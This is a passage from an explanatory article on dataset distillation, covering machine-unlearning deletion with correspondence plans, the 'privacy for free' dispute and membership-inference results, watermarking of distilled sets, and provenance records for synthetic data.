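The check usually passes when clusters are large. In a cluster of 1,000 originals, removing one that is 3 away from the average moves the average by 0.003. On a randomly placed grid with a spacing of 0.1, this changes the rounded value about 3% of the time. In the cluster of 7, 8 and 12, removing 12 moves the average by 1.5, so the rounded value always changes.

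Over 1,000 deletions, the first method was 584 times faster than repeating ordinary k-means on a dataset with a million records, but only 2.2 times faster on MNIST, which has 784 features per image. A second method splits the data at random, clusters each part, then clusters the resulting averages, so a deletion affects only one part and the final step. This method was 13 to 71 times faster than repeating k-means.

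Both methods need saved intermediate results as well as a final correspondence plan, because an original can affect the outcome at any step, including steps not reflected in the final assignments.

GECC uses ordinary k-means, so meeting this standard requires condensing the data again. On Reddit that takes about five seconds, although a strict deletion would also repeat the search for mixing weights if the deleted post had influenced it. Any model trained on the old synthetic set must also be discarded. A shortcut would be more useful for a slow method such as GCond, but GCond has no generating plan to base one on.

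### Why a retrospective plan can't guarantee deletion

A plan computed afterwards doesn't show which synthetic examples contain information from an original. In the earlier distribution-matching example, the originals 0, 1, 2, 3, 12 and 13 produced synthetic examples at 4.67 and 5.67. A nearest-point plan would assign 13 entirely to 5.67. Deleting only 5.67 would still leave 13's contribution in the example at 4.67, which distribution matching would have put at 3.1 without 13.

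Replacing 5.67 with the average of the other originals in its column wouldn't help either, because 5.67 was never the average of that column, and 4.67 would still be wrong. Steering plans, such as OPTICAL's, have the same problem, because an original with no share in the final plan may have influenced an image earlier.

### What a trace gives away

Deletion and privacy are separate problems, and a trace that makes deletion easier can make privacy worse. Ginart and colleagues point out that an algorithm could publish its entire dataset and still support deletion, by publishing it again without the deleted record.

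The plan has a row for every original example. If the rows have names or other identifiers, anyone who reads the published plan can see who was in the dataset, and could learn that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. The data holder can avoid this by keeping the plan private and releasing only the synthetic set.

The synthetic set can still reveal individuals. When a column has a single contributor, a generating method such as k-means copies that original. An average of several originals can also reveal one of them when the average changes. If someone publishes an average of 9 for three originals, then 7.5 for the two left after a deletion, a reader can work out that the deleted original was 3 × 9 − 2 × 7.5 = 12.

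### The dispute over "privacy for free"

In 2022, Dong and colleagues argued that dataset distillation protects privacy as a by-product. Their main evidence was the result mentioned earlier, that membership inference (guessing whether an example was in the original set) did no better than chance when the synthetic images started as noise. They also showed that, for linear networks, the effect of one original on the trained model is at most proportional to M/N, where M is the number of synthetic examples and N is the number of originals, as long as that original wasn't used as a starting image.

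They did find leakage from starting images, which also matters for other methods. Nian and colleagues suggest that developers could publish GDM's artificial graphs to explain a model without leaking training data, but GDM starts each artificial graph from a piece of a real training graph.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) replied a few months later, in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, that the evidence didn't support the claim. Dong and colleagues had compared distillation with training on a random 1% of the originals. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the attacker's accuracy above 50%, and reported 92.8% for the random sample and 1.06% for distribution matching. But they tested the random sample on only the selected photographs and an equal number of others, while they tested distillation on the whole dataset. Over the whole dataset, the random sample's advantage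 is 1.6%, and the difference from distillation isn't statistically significant.

This correction also shows that an average score doesn't measure how exposed any one person is. The random sample exposes 1% of the photographs completely, yet scores about as well as distillation because the other 99% are safe.

Carlini and colleagues therefore tried a worst case. They removed all but one or two photographs from one CIFAR-10 class, distilled the dataset and trained models on the result. They could always tell from the models whether the class had included the second photograph. When a class has so few originals, all its synthetic images have to come from them.

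They also objected to the theory. With linear features, distribution matching only shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the originals. This unsurprisingly reveals little about any one original, and it can't make the images much better for training.

Instead, they recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the probabilities of different outcomes. DP-SGD provides this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise during training. Using the same network, DP-SGD reached 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a formal privacy guarantee, while distribution matching reached 59% without one.

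### Leakage from newer methods

Newer distillation methods seem to leak more. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Turning Black Box into White Box* (March 2026) that they could infer membership from CIFAR-10 sets made by five trajectory-matching methods. Their attack assumes access to the synthetic set itself. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 70% to 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Leakage tended to rise with the quality of the synthetic set. An attacker could guess whether an example was in the original data with 70% accuracy from a set that trained a classifier to 54.6% accuracy, and with 94% accuracy from a set that trained one to 83.2%. Chen and colleagues think that matching training trajectories lets an attacker train a close copy of the original network. The attack was weaker on datasets with more classes. With 100 images per class from one method, its accuracy fell from 88%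 on CIFAR-10 to 74% on CIFAR-100.

These results don't directly contradict those of Dong and colleagues, who tested different methods and much smaller sets. The new sets contained up to 1,000 images per class, or a quarter as many as the originals used to make them. Chen and colleagues accept that older methods may offer some privacy.

There is also a reason to be cautious about the new figures. According to the paper, the attacker learned what members look like from a fifth of the training data, which the researchers had kept out of distillation. If that description is exact, the attacker may partly be recognising which image collection a photograph belongs to.

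The study also reports "recovering" training samples with success rates of up to 95%, counting a generated image as a success if a classifier put it in the intended class. A convincing new picture of a horse would pass this test, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of the images were copies of real photographs.

Adding noise during distillation, or to the finished images and labels, might reduce the leakage, but Chen and colleagues expect it to make the synthetic set less useful. They also warn that unusual records are at greater risk than typical ones. A small effective number of contributors to a generating plan would be one warning sign, though a large number does not guarantee privacy.

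### Tracing leaked copies

Watermarking is instead used to identify who leaked a copy of a synthetic set. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Compression to Accountability*, developed SubPopMark, a method for owners who have a finished distilled set but no access to the originals or the distillation process.

The owner alters part of the set so that models trained on it do slightly better on a particular kind of image within each class. Each authorised user gets a slightly different version. To check a suspicious model, the owner runs it on test images and compares its outputs with those of reference models. The closest match indicates whether the model was trained on the protected set and, if so, on which user's copy.

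A watermark could identify who leaked a synthetic image, but not the original photographs used to make it. Liang and colleagues say that distilled datasets do not preserve the link between synthetic images and individual originals, and their method works without that link.

### Recording how each synthetic example was made

In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (October 2026), Chang and Zhu proposed recording how synthetic items are generated before trying to attribute a model's behaviour to them. The record would link each source to the synthetic item it produced, then to a fixed version of the training set, a particular training run and the behaviour in question.

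They give a simple argument for recording the source when a synthetic item is generated. Suppose that in one case source A generates an item, and in another case source B generates an identical item that someone later labels with A. If the records don't distinguish the source that generated an item from a label added later, they are the same in both cases, and no attribution method that uses only those records can tell whether A was the source.

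Chang and Zhu therefore label each link by type, distinguishing "generated-from" from "matched-to". A generating plan contains generated-from links, and a retrospective plan contains matched-to links. If both were put in a table headed "source", readers could not tell which type each link was.

Chang and Zhu's case study is a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over patients between carers. They could connect training items to two training runs and their outputs, but couldn't fully reconstruct how the items had been made. Some records listed a text generator without its exact version, and individual clips had no record of the speech software and code. Chang and Zhu didn't estimate any item's influence, and they describe generation records as necessary but not sufficient for attribution.

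For a distilled image, a useful record would include the starting photograph, the version of the original set, the code and random seeds, the networks used for matching, and any plan that guided the optimiser. With these, someone could repeat the distillation with a chosen original example left out and measure what changes.
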